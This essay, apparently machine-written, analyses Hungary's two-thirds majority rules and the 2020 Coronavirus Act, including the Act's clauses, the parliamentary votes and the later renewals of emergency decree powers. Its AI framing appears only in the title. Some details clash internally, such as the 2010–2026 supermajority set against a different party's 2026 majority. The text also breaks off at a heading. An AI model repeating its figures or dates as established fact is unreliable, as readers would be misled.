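# Dominant-Party Supermajorities and Emergency Powers: Hungary's 2020 Coronavirus Act and Its Lessons for AI Emergency Authority

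## Hungary's two-thirds rules and emergency powers before March 2020

Hungary is a parliamentary republic whose constitution, the Fundamental Law, took effect in 2012. Many decisions under it need a two-thirds vote in parliament, including amending the constitution, changing the laws on courts and elections, choosing constitutional judges, and declaring most kinds of emergency. This supermajority requirement is meant to make a government win support outside its own party. But from 2010 to 2026, except for about three years after early 2015, a single alliance held two-thirds of the seats and could pass all of these measures alone. In March 2020 it used its votes to let the government override Acts of parliament by decree, with no end date. Requiring a supermajority for emergency powers over artificial intelligence likewise assumes that no one party can supply the votes, an assumption that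 failed in Hungary.

### The National Assembly and its two ways of counting

Hungary's parliament, the National Assembly, has a single chamber. It had 386 seats until 2014 and has had 199 since. Bakó (2022) points out in *Governing Without Being in Power?* that Hungary, having no second chamber, has always used the two-thirds vote for matters that call for wider agreement.

Hungary has two versions of the two-thirds rule, which its lawyers call the "big" and the "small" two-thirds. The big one counts all members, present or not, so it takes 133 votes in a house of 199. It applies to amendments of the Fundamental Law and to the election of constitutional judges, the prosecutor general and several other senior officials. The small one counts only the members present. It applies to cardinal acts, which are laws, or parts of laws, on subjects the Fundamental Law reserves for this procedure. (The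 English text in the Venice Commission's *Fundamental Law of Hungary* (2021) mostly calls them "implementing acts". The Venice Commission is the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law.) Ordinary Acts need a simple majority of those present, and the house has a quorum when more than half of its members attend.

| Decision | Rule | Votes needed with all 199 present | Votes needed with 100 present |
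|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Act | More than half of members present | 100 | 51 |
| Cardinal act | Two-thirds of members present | 133 | 67 |
| Constitutional amendment | Two-thirds of all members | 133 | Cannot pass |

Under the small two-thirds rule, a bill needs at least two votes in favour for every member present who does not support it. An alliance with 133 seats, facing 66 opponents who all attend, can therefore pass a bill with one of its own members absent, but not two. If some opponents stay away, more of its members can be absent. A walkout, a natural form of protest for a minority, therefore makes a cardinal act easier to pass.

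Szentgáli-Tóth, in *Organic Laws/Cardinal Laws*, counts about 35 fields of legislation as cardinal. Most concern the basic institutions of the state, including the National Assembly, the Constitutional Court, the judiciary, the central bank and elections. The detailed rules for emergencies are cardinal too. More than fifty constitutional systems have a special class of law like this, but France and Spain, the most influential models, require only an absolute majority, which a governing party or coalition usually has. Hungary's two-thirds requirement is much higher. The Constitutional Court can strike down a law that needed a two-thirds majority but passed without one.

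Bakó notes that certain procedural decisions, such as taking a bill through the urgent procedure, required a four-fifths majority. An alliance with two-thirds of the seats needed other parties' votes for these decisions, but their refusal could only slow a bill down.

### What the rules were for

The two-thirds laws date from the end of communist rule. In the summer of 1989 the ruling Hungarian Socialist Workers' Party negotiated a new constitutional order with the Opposition Roundtable, a group of democratic parties and movements. Halmai, in *The Evolution and Gestalt of the Hungarian Constitution*, attributes the outcome largely to both sides' uncertainty about who would win the first free election. Each feared leaving the rules to a parliament that the other might control. They settled on a system that assumed several parties, coalition government and, for some decisions, the consent of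 the opposition. At first nearly every law on the structure of government or on fundamental rights needed a two-thirds majority.

Requiring a two-thirds majority for so many laws made everyday government too difficult. In 1990 the largest governing party and the largest opposition party, the liberal Alliance of Free Democrats, made a pact that sharply cut the number of such laws. In return, the Free Democrats received the right to nominate the president of the republic. For the laws that remained on the list, the requirement still moved power from the government to parliament, according to Szentgáli-Tóth, because a government's own majority would normally fall short of two-thirds.

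Bakó thinks that probably no one at the time imagined a single party reaching two-thirds alone. A coalition reached it quite soon, in the 1994 election, when the Socialist Party, successor to the old ruling party, won an absolute majority by itself and more than two-thirds together with the Free Democrats. The two parties could have written a new constitution without anyone else, but they chose to let the parliamentary committee drafting it adopt a proposal only with the support of five of the six parties in parliament. If the committee failed to agree, the existing provision would stay. In 1996 the draft fell short of two-thirds anyway, because part of the Socialist Party's left wing would not vote for it.

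The threshold may have worked in this episode because the majority, made up of two parties and several factions, could not simply push a text through. Or the real restraint may have been the five-of-six rule, which the coalition had adopted voluntarily and could have dropped. Neither restraint was present in 2010, when the majority had no such internal divisions and no self-imposed rule.

### Emergency powers in early 2020

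At the start of 2020 the Fundamental Law provided for six kinds of emergency, called special legal orders. The National Assembly could declare four of them by a two-thirds vote. A state of national crisis (for war or the danger of war) and a state of emergency (for armed revolt or mass violence) needed two-thirds of all members, while a state of preventive defence and a state of terrorist threat needed two-thirds of members present. In a surprise invasion the government could act at once.

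The sixth kind, the state of danger, also required no vote. Under Article 53, the government itself could declare it if a natural disaster or industrial accident endangered life and property. The drafters were evidently thinking of floods and chemical spills, where speed counts and the threat to democracy looks small. Article 53 did not mention epidemics. However, the Hungarian Parliament's *Act on disaster management* (2011), usually called the Disaster Management Act, is the cardinal act that fills in the details, and its list of disasters includes human epidemics, according to the Venice Commission's *Observatory on emergency situations*. It is doubtful whether an Act can stretch a constitutional definition in this way. The government nonetheless cited Article 53 when it declared a state of danger over the coronavirus on 11 March 2020, in its *Government Decree 40/2020 (11 March) on the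 declaration of state of danger* (2020).

During a state of danger, the government could issue emergency decrees that suspended or departed from Acts of parliament. Article 54 also allowed it to restrict most fundamental rights further than in normal times, but not the right to life and dignity, the ban on torture or some guarantees of criminal procedure. No one could suspend the Fundamental Law itself or curtail the work of the Constitutional Court.

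Two further limits applied to the decrees, the first of which restricted their subjects. The government could depart from Acts only in the ways a cardinal act provided. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee, a human rights organisation in Budapest, explains that until June 2020 the Disaster Management Act contained a closed list of the areas that emergency decrees could cover.

The other limit was that an emergency decree lapsed after 15 days unless the government extended it "on the basis of an authorization from Parliament". Here, "authorisation act" means an Act that gives such permission, or any later Act by which parliament extends the emergency itself. The wording did not settle whether the National Assembly could give its permission in advance, for decrees that the government had not yet written. The Helsinki Committee reads Article 53 as requiring consent to particular decrees whose contents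 the members know. That reading fits the purpose of a 15-day limit, since a vote on unknown decrees checks very little, but the text does not state it explicitly.

Many accounts describe the 15-day limit wrongly. In the International Commission of Jurists' *A Facade of Legality* (2022), for example, parliament has to approve the state of danger itself, as well as the decrees, if either is to last beyond 15 days. Article 53 attached the limit to the decrees alone. The Venice Commission's observatory confirms that the declaration of March 2020 had no sunset clause (a provision that ends a power on a set date unless parliament votes to renew it), and that parliament's consent was needed neither to declare the state of danger nor to end it. Article 54 obliged the government to end it once the grounds for it had gone, but left the government to judge when that was. (The rule is different now.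 Under later amendments, the Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2023) reports, a state of danger lasts 30 days unless two-thirds of the members present authorise an extension.)

If the National Assembly had refused an authorisation in 2020, the existing decrees would have expired, but the state of danger would have continued, so the government could still have issued new decrees. Article 53 did not expressly bar it from issuing the same decree again.

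Article 53 also did not require a special majority for the authorisation. Where the Fundamental Law is silent, a simple majority of members present is enough, so any government with a working majority could have prolonged its decrees with its own votes. The two-thirds requirement protected the closed list of measures the government could take by decree, because only a cardinal act could widen it. That would still have constrained most governments, but the government of 2020 could meet both requirements with its own members' votes. The Coronavirus Act, which the Hungarian Parliament (2020) passed on 30 March, added to the listed measures a general power to override Acts.

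### How one alliance came to hold two-thirds

The alliance consists of Fidesz, a national-conservative party led by Viktor Orbán, and the much smaller Christian Democratic People's Party (KDNP). Bakó calls their union a gesture rather than a real coalition, since the KDNP has had almost no support of its own for years. The two parties vote as one in parliament, so they count as a single party for the purposes of a vote threshold. From 2010 they had a dominant-party supermajority, meaning that one party, or a permanent alliance that votes as one, has enough seats to meet the supermajority threshold alone.

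Their rise owed much to the collapse of their rivals. Halmai attributes that collapse to eight years of Socialist-led government marked by corruption and economic failure, and above all to a 2006 speech by the prime minister, Ferenc Gyurcsány. In the speech, which was leaked that September, he told his party's members of parliament that they had lied "morning, noon and night". Fidesz won the 2010 election with just over half of the vote, which the electoral system converted into more than two-thirds of the seats. In April 2011 the alliance passed the Fundamental Law with no votes from other parties. Fidesz told its critics that most of the opposition had excluded itself by boycotting the process.

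| Election | Share of list vote | Districts won | Seats | Share of seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 52.7% | 173 of 176 | 263 of 386 | 68.1% |
| 2014 | 44.9% | 96 of 106 | 133 of 199 | 66.8% |
| 2018 | 49.3% | 91 of 106 | 133 of 199 | 66.8% |
| 2022 | 54.1% | 87 of 106 | 135 of 199 | 67.8% |

In both 2014 and 2018, the alliance won exactly 133 seats, the minimum for a two-thirds majority. It lost two by-elections in early 2015 and did not regain its two-thirds majority until the 2018 election.

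In Hungary's mixed electoral system, voters choose a local member in a single-member district and also vote for a party list. In 2018, Fidesz–KDNP received slightly less than half of the list vote. As the table shows, it won 86 per cent of the districts but only 42 of the 93 list seats, or 45 per cent. Most of the seats it gained beyond its share of the vote therefore came from the districts, as they had in 2010 under the old electoral law. The law that the alliance passed in 2011 helps to explain its next two-thirds majorities, but it cannot explain the first.

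The new law raised the share of members elected in districts from 46 to 53 per cent and abolished the second round of voting. Under the old rules, a candidate without an absolute majority usually faced a runoff, in which opponents could unite behind one challenger. From 2014, the candidate with the most votes won, even with 40 per cent, and the opposition lost many districts because its vote was split among several parties.

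The 2011 law also introduced "winner compensation". Hungary had long added the votes of losing district candidates to their parties' list totals, so that those votes were not entirely wasted. The new law also credits the winner's party with the votes its candidate did not need to win. If the candidates in a district receive 20,000, 15,000 and 10,000 votes, the two losing parties add 15,000 and 10,000 votes to their list totals, and the winner's party, which already has the seat, adds about 5,000. Bakó cites a calculation by the political scientists Réka Várnagy and Gabriella Ilonszki that this was worth seven seats to the governing alliance in 2014. Without those seats, the alliance would have had 126, a comfortable majority but too few to amend the constitution.

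The district map also helped Fidesz. Districts that leaned towards the opposition tended to have more voters, so each vote there counted for less. Before the 2022 election, the 21 Research Institute, a Hungarian think tank, estimated that a united opposition would need 3 to 4 per cent more votes than Fidesz to win the same parliamentary majority. Six opposition parties united that year behind joint candidates and a common list, but still lost. Fidesz–KDNP won 54 per cent of the list vote, which would have given it a majority under almost any system, but well under two-thirds of the seats under a purely proportional one.

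The district boundaries are cardinal provisions, so an opposition that won only an ordinary majority could not have redrawn them. But the formula favors whichever party comes first in most districts, and in 2026 it gave a different party an even larger majority.

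## The Coronavirus Act of March 2020, clause by clause and vote by vote

On the evening of Friday, 20 March 2020, nine days after declaring the state of danger, the government sent the National Assembly a coronavirus bill, *A koronavírus elleni védekezésről* (Miniszterelnökség [Prime Minister's Office], 2020). The government had some reason to hurry, because under the 15-day rule its first emergency decrees would lapse around 26 March unless parliament let it extend them. But the bill went much further than an extension. It gave the government a general power to override Acts of parliament, and it gave parliament's consent in advance to decrees not yet written. The National Assembly passed it ten days later, with small changes, as Act XII of 2020.

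### What the Act contained

The official English text is the National Assembly of Hungary's *Act XII of 2020 on the containment of coronavirus* (2020). Section 1 ties the Act to the state of danger declared on 11 March, so the government could not have used it in a later emergency.

Section 2 let the government suspend Acts by decree, depart from their provisions and take "other extraordinary measures". This power added to those in the Disaster Management Act and, unlike them, was not confined to a closed list of subjects. Its purposes were to protect the life, health, person, property and rights of citizens, and the stability of the national economy. The section's second paragraph allowed the government to use the power only to prevent, control or end this epidemic or avert its harmful effects, and only as far as was necessary and proportionate.

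The Prime Minister's Office (Miniszterelnökség) explained that no one could foresee which measures the epidemic would require, so the bill specified their purpose but not what they could cover. That was a fair argument for some flexibility in March 2020. But an epidemic's harmful effects include unemployment and public debt, which can outlast the disease by years. The constitutional lawyer Renáta Uitz objects in *Hungary's Enabling Act* (2020) that the mandate reached far beyond the health crisis.

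The government already had considerable powers. In a background note published the day after the vote, the Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2020) explained that the Disaster Management Act allowed the government, in a state of danger, to stop traffic, keep people off the streets, ban gatherings, evacuate areas and put companies under state supervision. In an epidemic, a separate health law let the authorities close institutions and restrict travel between regions without a special legal order. The committee accepted that fighting the epidemic or softening its economic effects might still require steps that neither law permitted. It concluded that Hungary needed an authorisation act, but one with limits on its duration and content.

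Section 3 removed the time limit on emergency decrees by authorising the government to extend them until the end of the state of danger, which only the government could declare over. It also confirmed the decrees issued since 11 March. In its notes to the bill, the Prime Minister's Office stressed that the authorisation also covered future measures and would stay in force without another vote. Parliament would have to vote only to withdraw its consent, either from all the decrees or from particular ones. It could not do so during a decree's first 15 days, when the decree was valid without its consent.

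This reversed the effect of doing nothing: a decree that would have lapsed without a vote now stayed in force without one.

Two sections dealt with oversight. Section 4 required the government to report regularly on its measures to parliament or, if parliament was not sitting, to the Speaker and the leaders of the parliamentary groups. Section 5 required the Constitutional Court's president and secretary-general to keep the court working, and allowed it to meet online.

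Section 6 suspended by-elections and referendums until the state of danger ended, after which the authorities had 15 days to call the missed ones. Uitz read the ban as covering regular elections too, but the text refers to by-elections, and the justice minister, Judit Varga, said the government expected to hold the 2022 general election as the constitution required. The governing alliance had won exactly 133 seats. During the ban, it could not lose a district to the opposition in a by-election, as it had twice in 2015, but it could not refill a vacant one either.

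Under section 8, parliament would decide on repealing the Act once the state of danger had ended, as it did in June 2020. This was not much of a legal barrier to earlier repeal, because, as the Hungarian Helsinki Committee notes, parliament could have repealed or amended the Act at any time by passing another act. Many critics nonetheless read section 8 as a further barrier, because it let the government choose the timing of repeal.

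Section 10, printed in full in the official gazette Magyar Közlöny as *2020. évi XII. törvény a koronavírus elleni védekezésről* (2020), changed the Criminal Code. It made obstructing a quarantine or similar measure a crime punishable by up to three years in prison, or up to eight if someone died. It also created a new form of scaremongering, punishable by one to five years, which covered anyone who publicly spread an untrue fact, or a true fact in distorted form, in a way capable of hindering the "efficiency of protection". This offence applied during any special legal order, not only this epidemic. Domokos Lázár, a legal researcher writing in the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *A state in danger*, argues that there is no objective measure of what hinders protection, and that the threat of prosecution alone could intimidate journalists even if judges later acquitted them.

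### Which majority each part needed

Section 9 lists the cardinal parts of the Act. Section 3 is not among them, so by default it needed only a simple majority, as did the other unlisted parts.

| Part of the Act | Subject | Majority needed |
|---|---|---|
| Section 2 | General power to override Acts by decree | Two-thirds of members present |
| Section 3 | Advance consent to extending decrees, and its withdrawal | More than half of members present |
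| Section 4 | Reports to parliament | More than half of members present |
| Section 5 | Working of the Constitutional Court | Two-thirds of members present |
| Section 6(1) and (2) | Dissolution of local councils; by-elections | Two-thirds of members present |
| Section 6(3) | Referendums | More than half of members present |
| Section 8 | Repeal after the emergency | More than half of members present |
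| Section 10 | New criminal offences | More than half of members present |

Press reports described the voting requirement more simply. Gorondi (2020), in *Hungary approves extra government powers, with no end date* for the Associated Press, wrote that the bill needed 133 votes. The Budapest Business Journal's *Coronavirus law giving govt extraordinary powers passes*, based on a report by the state news agency MTI, reported that it needed a two-thirds majority, as did Szilagyi (2020) in *Hungarian parliament passes controversial legislation granting unlimited power to government*.

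The 133-vote threshold applies to constitutional amendments. About 190 members voted on 30 March, so if everyone present voted, the cardinal parts of this Act needed 127 or 128 votes. The rest, including the open-ended extension, needed 96.

All the evidence indicates that section 3 needed only a simple majority. The cover letter to the bill names only the cardinal parts as needing two-thirds. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee, a strong critic of the Act, states that more than half of the members present could change section 3(1). Orbán accepted the point in the debate of 23 March. He told the opposition that he understood why parliament's right to withdraw consent meant little to them, since a simple majority would decide and his side had one, "indeed a two-thirds majority" (Orbán 2020, *Prime Minister Viktor Orbán's statement in Parliament, responding to reactions*).

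The supermajority check therefore never protected the end date. A government with 100 seats could not have passed section 2, but it could have passed section 3 alone. It could then have kept every decree the Disaster Management Act allowed, from curfews to state supervision of companies, in force for as long as it chose to maintain the state of danger.

In *A 2020. március 11-én kihirdetett veszélyhelyzet alkotmányossági problémái* (2020), the public lawyer Zoltán Szente traces this gap to Article 53 of the constitution, which sets no time limit on parliament's consent. Szente suggests that the drafters may have assumed that a properly working parliament would never give unlimited consent. Parliament gave it in 2020, and Szente calls the rule mistaken as well as sketchy.

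Szente also argues that the Act was unconstitutional. On this view, parliament's power to authorise extensions is also a duty to review the government's decrees, so parliament must keep meeting during the emergency. Consent to decrees that do not yet exist is hard to reconcile with that duty. Szente further argues that the whole state of danger lacked a legal basis, because Article 53 requires a natural disaster or industrial accident, and the Disaster Management Act classes epidemics as "other" dangers. Parliament could have fixed this by reclassifying epidemics as natural disasters in that cardinal act. It is odd that the alliance did not do so, since it had the votes.

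The two majority requirements also applied to undoing the Act. If only a simple majority of a later parliament had opposed the government's use of the powers, it could have withdrawn consent under section 3, and each new decree would then have lapsed after 15 days. But it could not have repealed section 2, so the government could have kept issuing decrees on any subject connected with the epidemic.

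### The argument over the end date

The opposition parties would have voted for the bill if it had included a 90-day deadline and left out the scaremongering offence, according to Index, at the time Hungary's largest independent news site. Tamás Harangozó, a Socialist member of parliament, told the Associated Press that the opposition agreed to give the government much wider powers than the constitution did, provided that the powers had a time limit and parliament could extend them. The Democratic Coalition, the party of former prime minister Ferenc Gyurcsány, wanted a review every 15 days.

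Orbán refused a 90-day limit on 23 March. He argued mainly that the bill gave parliament more control than a deadline would. With a 90-day mandate, he suggested, the government would be free to act for 90 days, whereas under the bill it would need parliament's support every day. "You can take it back tomorrow morning, if you so decide," he told the members. He also argued that 90 days was too short. The aim was to slow the infection so that hospitals could cope, and the better this worked, the longer the epidemic would last. In three months, he said, everyone would be much worse off.

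The government also argued that if the virus kept members away and parliament lost its quorum, no one could renew the decrees. As Szilagyi reports the argument, a fixed deadline could then leave the country without legal rules at the peak of the outbreak. The risk was real. One government member went into voluntary quarantine on the day of the debate, after attending an event with a man who later tested positive, and the constitution did not allow members to vote remotely. If decrees did lapse, the government might have had no lawful way to replace them. Szente, a critic of the Act, holds that it could not simply reissue a decree that parliament had failed to extend, since that would make the need for consent pointless.

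Supporters of the bill also pointed to the remaining limits on the government's power. President János Áder, who signed the Act, argued that the authorisation was conditional rather than indefinite because it would end with the epidemic, and that the government could use it only against the epidemic and its effects. No one could suspend the constitution, and the Constitutional Court continued to sit. Orbán warned the opposition against following Romania, where, he said, governments could change laws by emergency decree even in normal times and parliament had to wait six months to annul them.

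The Act's text contradicts several of these claims. Section 3 let parliament withdraw only its consent to the extension of decrees. Index pointed out at the time that the power to end the state of danger stayed with the government "no matter what politicians on either side keep saying". Orbán said he wanted parliament, rather than the government, to decide when the state of danger ended, and Gergely Gulyás, the minister in charge of the Prime Minister's Office, said the bill would let parliament end it. Uitz, on the other side, read the Act the same way.

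If parliament could not meet to renew the decrees, it could not meet to withdraw its consent either, so the daily control that Orbán described would not have existed in the very situation the government feared. A narrower clause could have dealt with the danger, for example by setting a 90-day limit and suspending it while parliament lacked a quorum. The alliance could also have amended the constitution to allow remote voting, but Gorondi reports that the government said it had no plans to do so. Parliament kept meeting through the spring, although no one could have been sure of that on 23 March.

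Other governments accepted deadlines in the same weeks. The French parliament allowed a state of health emergency of up to two months, after which the government had to ask for an extension, and the Romanian parliament approved 30 days in an online vote, according to Uitz. The Hungarian government's own comparison lists a one-month limit that Bulgaria's parliament had set and already extended once.

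How much would 90 days have changed in Hungary? The alliance could have renewed the powers with its own votes, and Orbán said as much. An end date alone would not have forced the government to give anything up. Critics had an example of this at hand in the "crisis caused by mass immigration". The government declared it in 2015 and had kept extending it ever since, although, Gyurcsány told parliament, the average number of illegal arrivals had fallen below one a day. (It was not one of the special legal orders, but it gave the police and other authorities extra powers.)

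A renewal vote would still have had some value. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee argued that it would have given the opposition a regular occasion to question particular decrees and make the government justify them in public. Ending the powers under section 3 would have required members of the governing parties to turn openly against their own government, which the committee thought unlikely. With a deadline, the government itself would have had to bring the matter before parliament.

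Public debate could stop a bill even with this majority. Uitz describes a bill from the same weeks that would have placed elected mayors under government-appointed committees. The government withdrew it after an outcry in Hungary and abroad. Decrees don't allow for this kind of debate, because they take effect before anyone can object.

The Constitutional Court was a weaker safeguard than the government suggested. The government, the commissioner for fundamental rights and a quarter of the members of parliament were among those who could ask it to review a decree. A quarter meant 50 members, and 52 had voted against the government on 23 March, so an application from the opposition needed almost all of them, from the right-wing Jobbik to the Socialists. The court had no deadline to decide. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee and other organisations had proposed a short deadline, such as three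 days, and allowing individual members or group leaders to apply, which would have required only a change to the law on the court. The governing alliance had also chosen every judge on the court.

### The votes of 23 and 30 March

The government wanted the bill passed on Tuesday, 24 March, one day after the debate. That required a four-fifths vote to depart from parliament's timetable rules. The motion failed, with 137 votes in favour and 52 against, or 72 per cent support. Daily News Hungary reports that the votes in favour came from Fidesz, the KDNP, representatives of national minorities and four members of the far-right party Mi Hazánk. Jobbik, the Socialists, the Democratic Coalition, two green parties and four independents voted against, citing the bill's lack of a time limit.

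Before the vote, according to Portfolio's *Opposition parties block rushed vote on 'Lex Covid'*, Fidesz group leader Máté Kocsis told the opposition that they could simply leave the chamber instead of voting for the motion, and that his side would take all the responsibility. The request makes sense if the four-fifths rule counted only the members present, because the motion would then have passed if 18 of its 52 opponents had walked out.

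A second motion that day, to fast-track the bill within the normal rules, needed a two-thirds majority and passed by 152 votes to 31. The alliance could have passed it alone, but 15 more members voted for it than for the first motion, so part of the opposition must have supported it. This fits the opposition's claim that it wanted a quick law with a time limit.

| Date | Decision | Majority needed | For | Against | Result |
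|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 March | Depart from the house rules and vote the next day | Four-fifths | 137 | 52 | Failed |
| 23 March | Put the bill on a fast track | Two-thirds | 152 | 31 | Passed |
| 30 March | Pass the Act | Two-thirds of members present for the cardinal parts, more than half for the rest | 137 or 138 | 53 | Passed |

The four-fifths rule was the only threshold that the alliance and its allies could not meet, and their failure to meet it delayed the Act by six days. Even a short delay could in principle have given the opposition bargaining power, because the first decrees were about to expire. Balázs Orbán, a government official, warned in an article for Index that without the Act the borders would reopen, shops would go back to normal and the economic relief would end. Gulyás said the government was considering whether to reissue the decrees by itself.

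But the government had another way to keep some of the measures in force. On 26 March the chief medical officer issued an order under the health law that replaced expiring decrees, including the entry ban and the closure of universities, according to Lázár's Heinrich Böll Foundation article. The alliance also knew it could pass the same text on 30 March whatever the opposition did. Orbán had told the opposition, "We will be able to manage this crisis without you." Kocsis had offered to discuss the scaremongering offence, saying that no life depended on it, but it stayed in the bill. The majority rejected the opposition's amendments.

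A rule requiring opposition votes for the Act itself would probably have produced a different law. The opposition parties had publicly offered their support in return for a 90-day limit and the removal of the scaremongering offence, which would have left the government with nearly all the powers it had asked for. The offer may not have been firm, because the parties knew that their votes were not needed and that they would not have to honour it. Still, the two sides differed little, and the four-fifths rule could not settle their differences because it applied only to the timetable.

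On 30 March the Act passed by 137 votes to 53, according to the Associated Press and MTI, or by 138 to 53, according to Index. Both figures may be right, because parliament may have voted separately on the provisions that needed two-thirds and on those that needed a simple majority. It did so in June, when it passed a law on leaving the state of danger, and the Budapest Business Journal's *Lawmakers vote to end govt emergency powers* gives slightly different totals for the two votes. Either March total was enough to pass every part of the Act. Even if its allies had voted against, the alliance would have had two-thirds of those present, with 133 votes to 57 or 58.

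Áder signed the Act within hours, and it took effect at midnight. The next day, Uitz reports, the government extended all its earlier emergency measures until the end of the state of danger. Another decree changed how the courts worked, with online trials in some cases and judgments without a trial in others.

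## How decree power was renewed from June 2020 to May 2026

The Coronavirus Act lasted 80 days, ten fewer than the limit that Orbán had refused. On 16 June 2020 the National Assembly passed one Act to end the state of danger and another to manage the return to normal law. Magyar Közlöny (2020) printed both the next day as Acts LVII and LVIII. The government ended the state of danger on 18 June. The Coronavirus Act ended at the same time, as did more than 150 emergency decrees, according to the Hungarian Helsinki Committee. But the government regained the power to override Acts within five months, and this time kept it without a break until May 2026.

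### What survived the first emergency

Act LVIII had more than 400 sections, one of which copied the Coronavirus Act's general override clause almost word for word into the permanent Disaster Management Act. Amnesty International Hungary's *Detailed analysis of the Transitional Act's provisions on special legal order* (2020) explains that in any later state of danger over an epidemic, the government would have the same broad power without needing a separate Act.

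In March 2020, the override clause had needed the votes of two-thirds of the members present, while advance consent to extending decrees had needed only a simple majority. Once the clause was permanent, a government with 100 seats could use the override power from the day it declared an emergency and prolong its decrees with its own majority's consent. A later parliament, however, would need a two-thirds vote to remove the clause, because it was part of a cardinal act. The supermajority requirement that had protected the limits on decree power therefore now made the override power harder to remove.

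Act LVIII also expanded a milder regime, the state of medical crisis, which is based on the health law, not the constitution. The government declares it alone, at first for six months, and can extend it as often as it finds necessary. Decrees issued under it never need parliament's consent. In principle they cannot override Acts, and the ordinary constitutional limits on restricting rights still apply. The government can still use them to ban events, ration access to health care and keep hospitals under commanders from the law enforcement agencies. It declared a medical crisis on the day the state of danger ended and, as the Hungarian Helsinki Committee records, maintained it until December 2022.

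The simplest explanation for why the government ended the emergency is that the first wave of the epidemic had passed. The preamble to Act LVII credits the government's fast and effective measures, and the government declared the next state of danger only when cases and hospital admissions were rising quickly. Only the government could end the state of danger, so it could have kept the emergency going through the summer, but it went four and a half months without the power to override Acts.

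Amnesty and the Helsinki Committee stress that the government had already secured the powers it wanted. Act LVIII turned many provisions of the lapsed decrees into ordinary law, some until a fixed date and others permanently, and kept the override clause available for the next emergency. This explains why the government lost so little by ending the emergency, but not why it did so in June, so the two explanations are compatible. Foreign criticism is a weaker explanation. It may have made an open-ended emergency embarrassing, and the next authorisation act did have an end date. But the alliance made the override clause permanent, even though critics had attacked it particularly hard.

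### Thirteen renewals

Between November 2020 and October 2025, the National Assembly voted thirteen times to let emergency decrees stay in force or the emergency itself continue, and it never refused an extension.

| Date | Legal instrument | Effect | Majority needed for the authorisation | Reported vote (for–against) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 June 2020 | Acts LVII and LVIII of 2020 | Emergency ends; override clause becomes permanent | Two-thirds of members present for the override clause | — |
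| 10 November 2020 | Act CIX of 2020 | 90 days, to 8 February 2021 | More than half of members present | 180–1 |
| 29 January 2021 | Government Decrees 26/2021 and 27/2021 | 15 days, to 22 February 2021 | No vote | No vote |
| 22 February 2021 | Act I of 2021 | 90 days, to 22 May 2021 | More than half of members present | 133–55 |
| 18 May 2021 | Act XL of 2021 | To the 15th day of the autumn session | More than half of members present | — |
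| 27 September 2021 | Act CII of 2021 | To 31 December 2021 | More than half of members present | — |
| 14 December 2021 | Act CXXX of 2021 | To 31 May 2022 | More than half of members present | — |
| 8 June 2022 | Act VI of 2022 | To 1 November 2022 | More than half of members present | 116–43 |
| November 2022 | Act XLII of 2022 | 180 days, to 29 May 2023 | Two-thirds of members present | — |
| Spring 2023 | Amendment of Act XLII | To 25 November 2023 | Two-thirds of members present | 132–58 |
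| Autumn 2023 | Amendment of Act XLII | To May 2024 | Two-thirds of members present | — |
| Spring 2024 | Amendment of Act XLII | To 19 November 2024 | Two-thirds of members present | 135–47 |
| November 2024 | Amendment of Act XLII | 180 days, to May 2025 | Two-thirds of members present | 130–49 |
| 29 April 2025 | Amendment of Act XLII | To 14 November 2025 | Two-thirds of members present | 131–45 |
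| 21 October 2025 | Act LXXVII of 2025, amending Act XLII | To 13 May 2026 | Two-thirds of members present | 127–56 |

### The 90-day limit in practice

The government declared a second state of danger on 3 November 2020. The override clause applied at once, without a vote, so the government needed parliament's consent only to keep its decrees in force beyond 15 days. The Hungarian Parliament gave that consent a week later in *Act CIX of 2020* (2020). As in March, the consent covered decrees not yet written, but under section 5 the Act would expire on the 90th day after its promulgation. The authorisation needed only a simple majority, because the Act's only cardinal provisions were some of those on local councils and by-elections.

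The new Act passed by 180 votes to 1, according to the Budapest Business Journal's *Lawmakers extend govt emergency powers for 90 days*, whereas 53 members had voted against the Coronavirus Act. In effect, the government had granted the 90-day limit that the opposition had asked for in March. It could still have used its earlier argument against the limit, that parliament might be unable to sit. The new Act's preamble warned of this, and the epidemic was much worse than in spring, with Orbán expecting 30,000 to 32,000 hospital patients by early December. The government accepted a deadline anyway, so the danger of losing a quorum had probably never been a decisive objection.

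The limit only partly explains the near-unanimous vote. Members voted during a steep rise in infections, and they were granting less than in March, because the override clause and the scaremongering offence were already permanent law and the new Act contained neither. Viktor Kazai, a critic of the Act, notes in *Power Grab in Times of Emergency* that the government already had very broad powers under the medical crisis. Still, the vote is evidence that the opposition's offer in March was sincere.

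The first deadline was 8 February 2021, when the decrees that depended on Act CIX would have expired without a new authorisation. On 29 January the government issued two decrees. Decree 26/2021 ended the second state of danger on 8 February. Decree 27/2021 declared a third from the same day and brought 70 of the expiring decrees back into force. Because the emergency was formally new, the constitution's 15-day limit on decrees without parliament's consent started again, so the 70 decrees could run until 22 February.

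By restarting the emergency, the government avoided the unsettled question of whether it could reissue a lapsed decree. Szente had said it could not. A government without a majority could in theory have declared one 15-day emergency after another in the same way, unless the Constitutional Court stopped it. This government had a majority and needed the restart for only two weeks. It could have asked parliament for an extension before 8 February, as it did before each of the later deadlines that year.

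On 22 February parliament passed Act I of 2021, which gave another authorisation for 90 days. The Hungarian Parliament's text of the bill lists the revived decrees individually and approves them. This time members knew what was in the decrees they were approving, as the Helsinki Committee thought the constitution required. But they approved them all in a single Act, which also consented in advance to whatever decrees the government issued next.

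This time the vote was 133 to 55, with one abstention, according to Debrecen Sun's *The Fidesz majority voted to extend the emergency* (2021). The opposition had supported an authorisation of the same length in November, so the 90-day limit alone was not enough to win its votes. Perhaps it had concluded from the events of 8 February that the limit restrained very little. It may also have objected to the Act's continued ban on by-elections and referendums, little more than a year before a general election. Its switch made no difference to the result. Telex's *Parliament extends COVID-19 ‘state of danger’ again* (2021) reports that Fidesz presented the vote as an endorsement, writing that parliament was giving "political recognition" to the steps the government had taken so far.

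After that, parliament stopped using 90-day periods. It postponed the expiry date of Act I in May, September and December 2021 instead of passing a new authorisation act each time. The May amendment automatically prolonged every decree issued under the Act, unless the government changed or repealed the decree. The original 90-day authorisation therefore lasted 15 months and was still in force during the general election of 3 April 2022.

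So the deadline required the government to return to parliament and win a vote, which the Coronavirus Act had not done. But because the alliance had a majority, this requirement did not end or shorten the emergency.

### From the epidemic to the war

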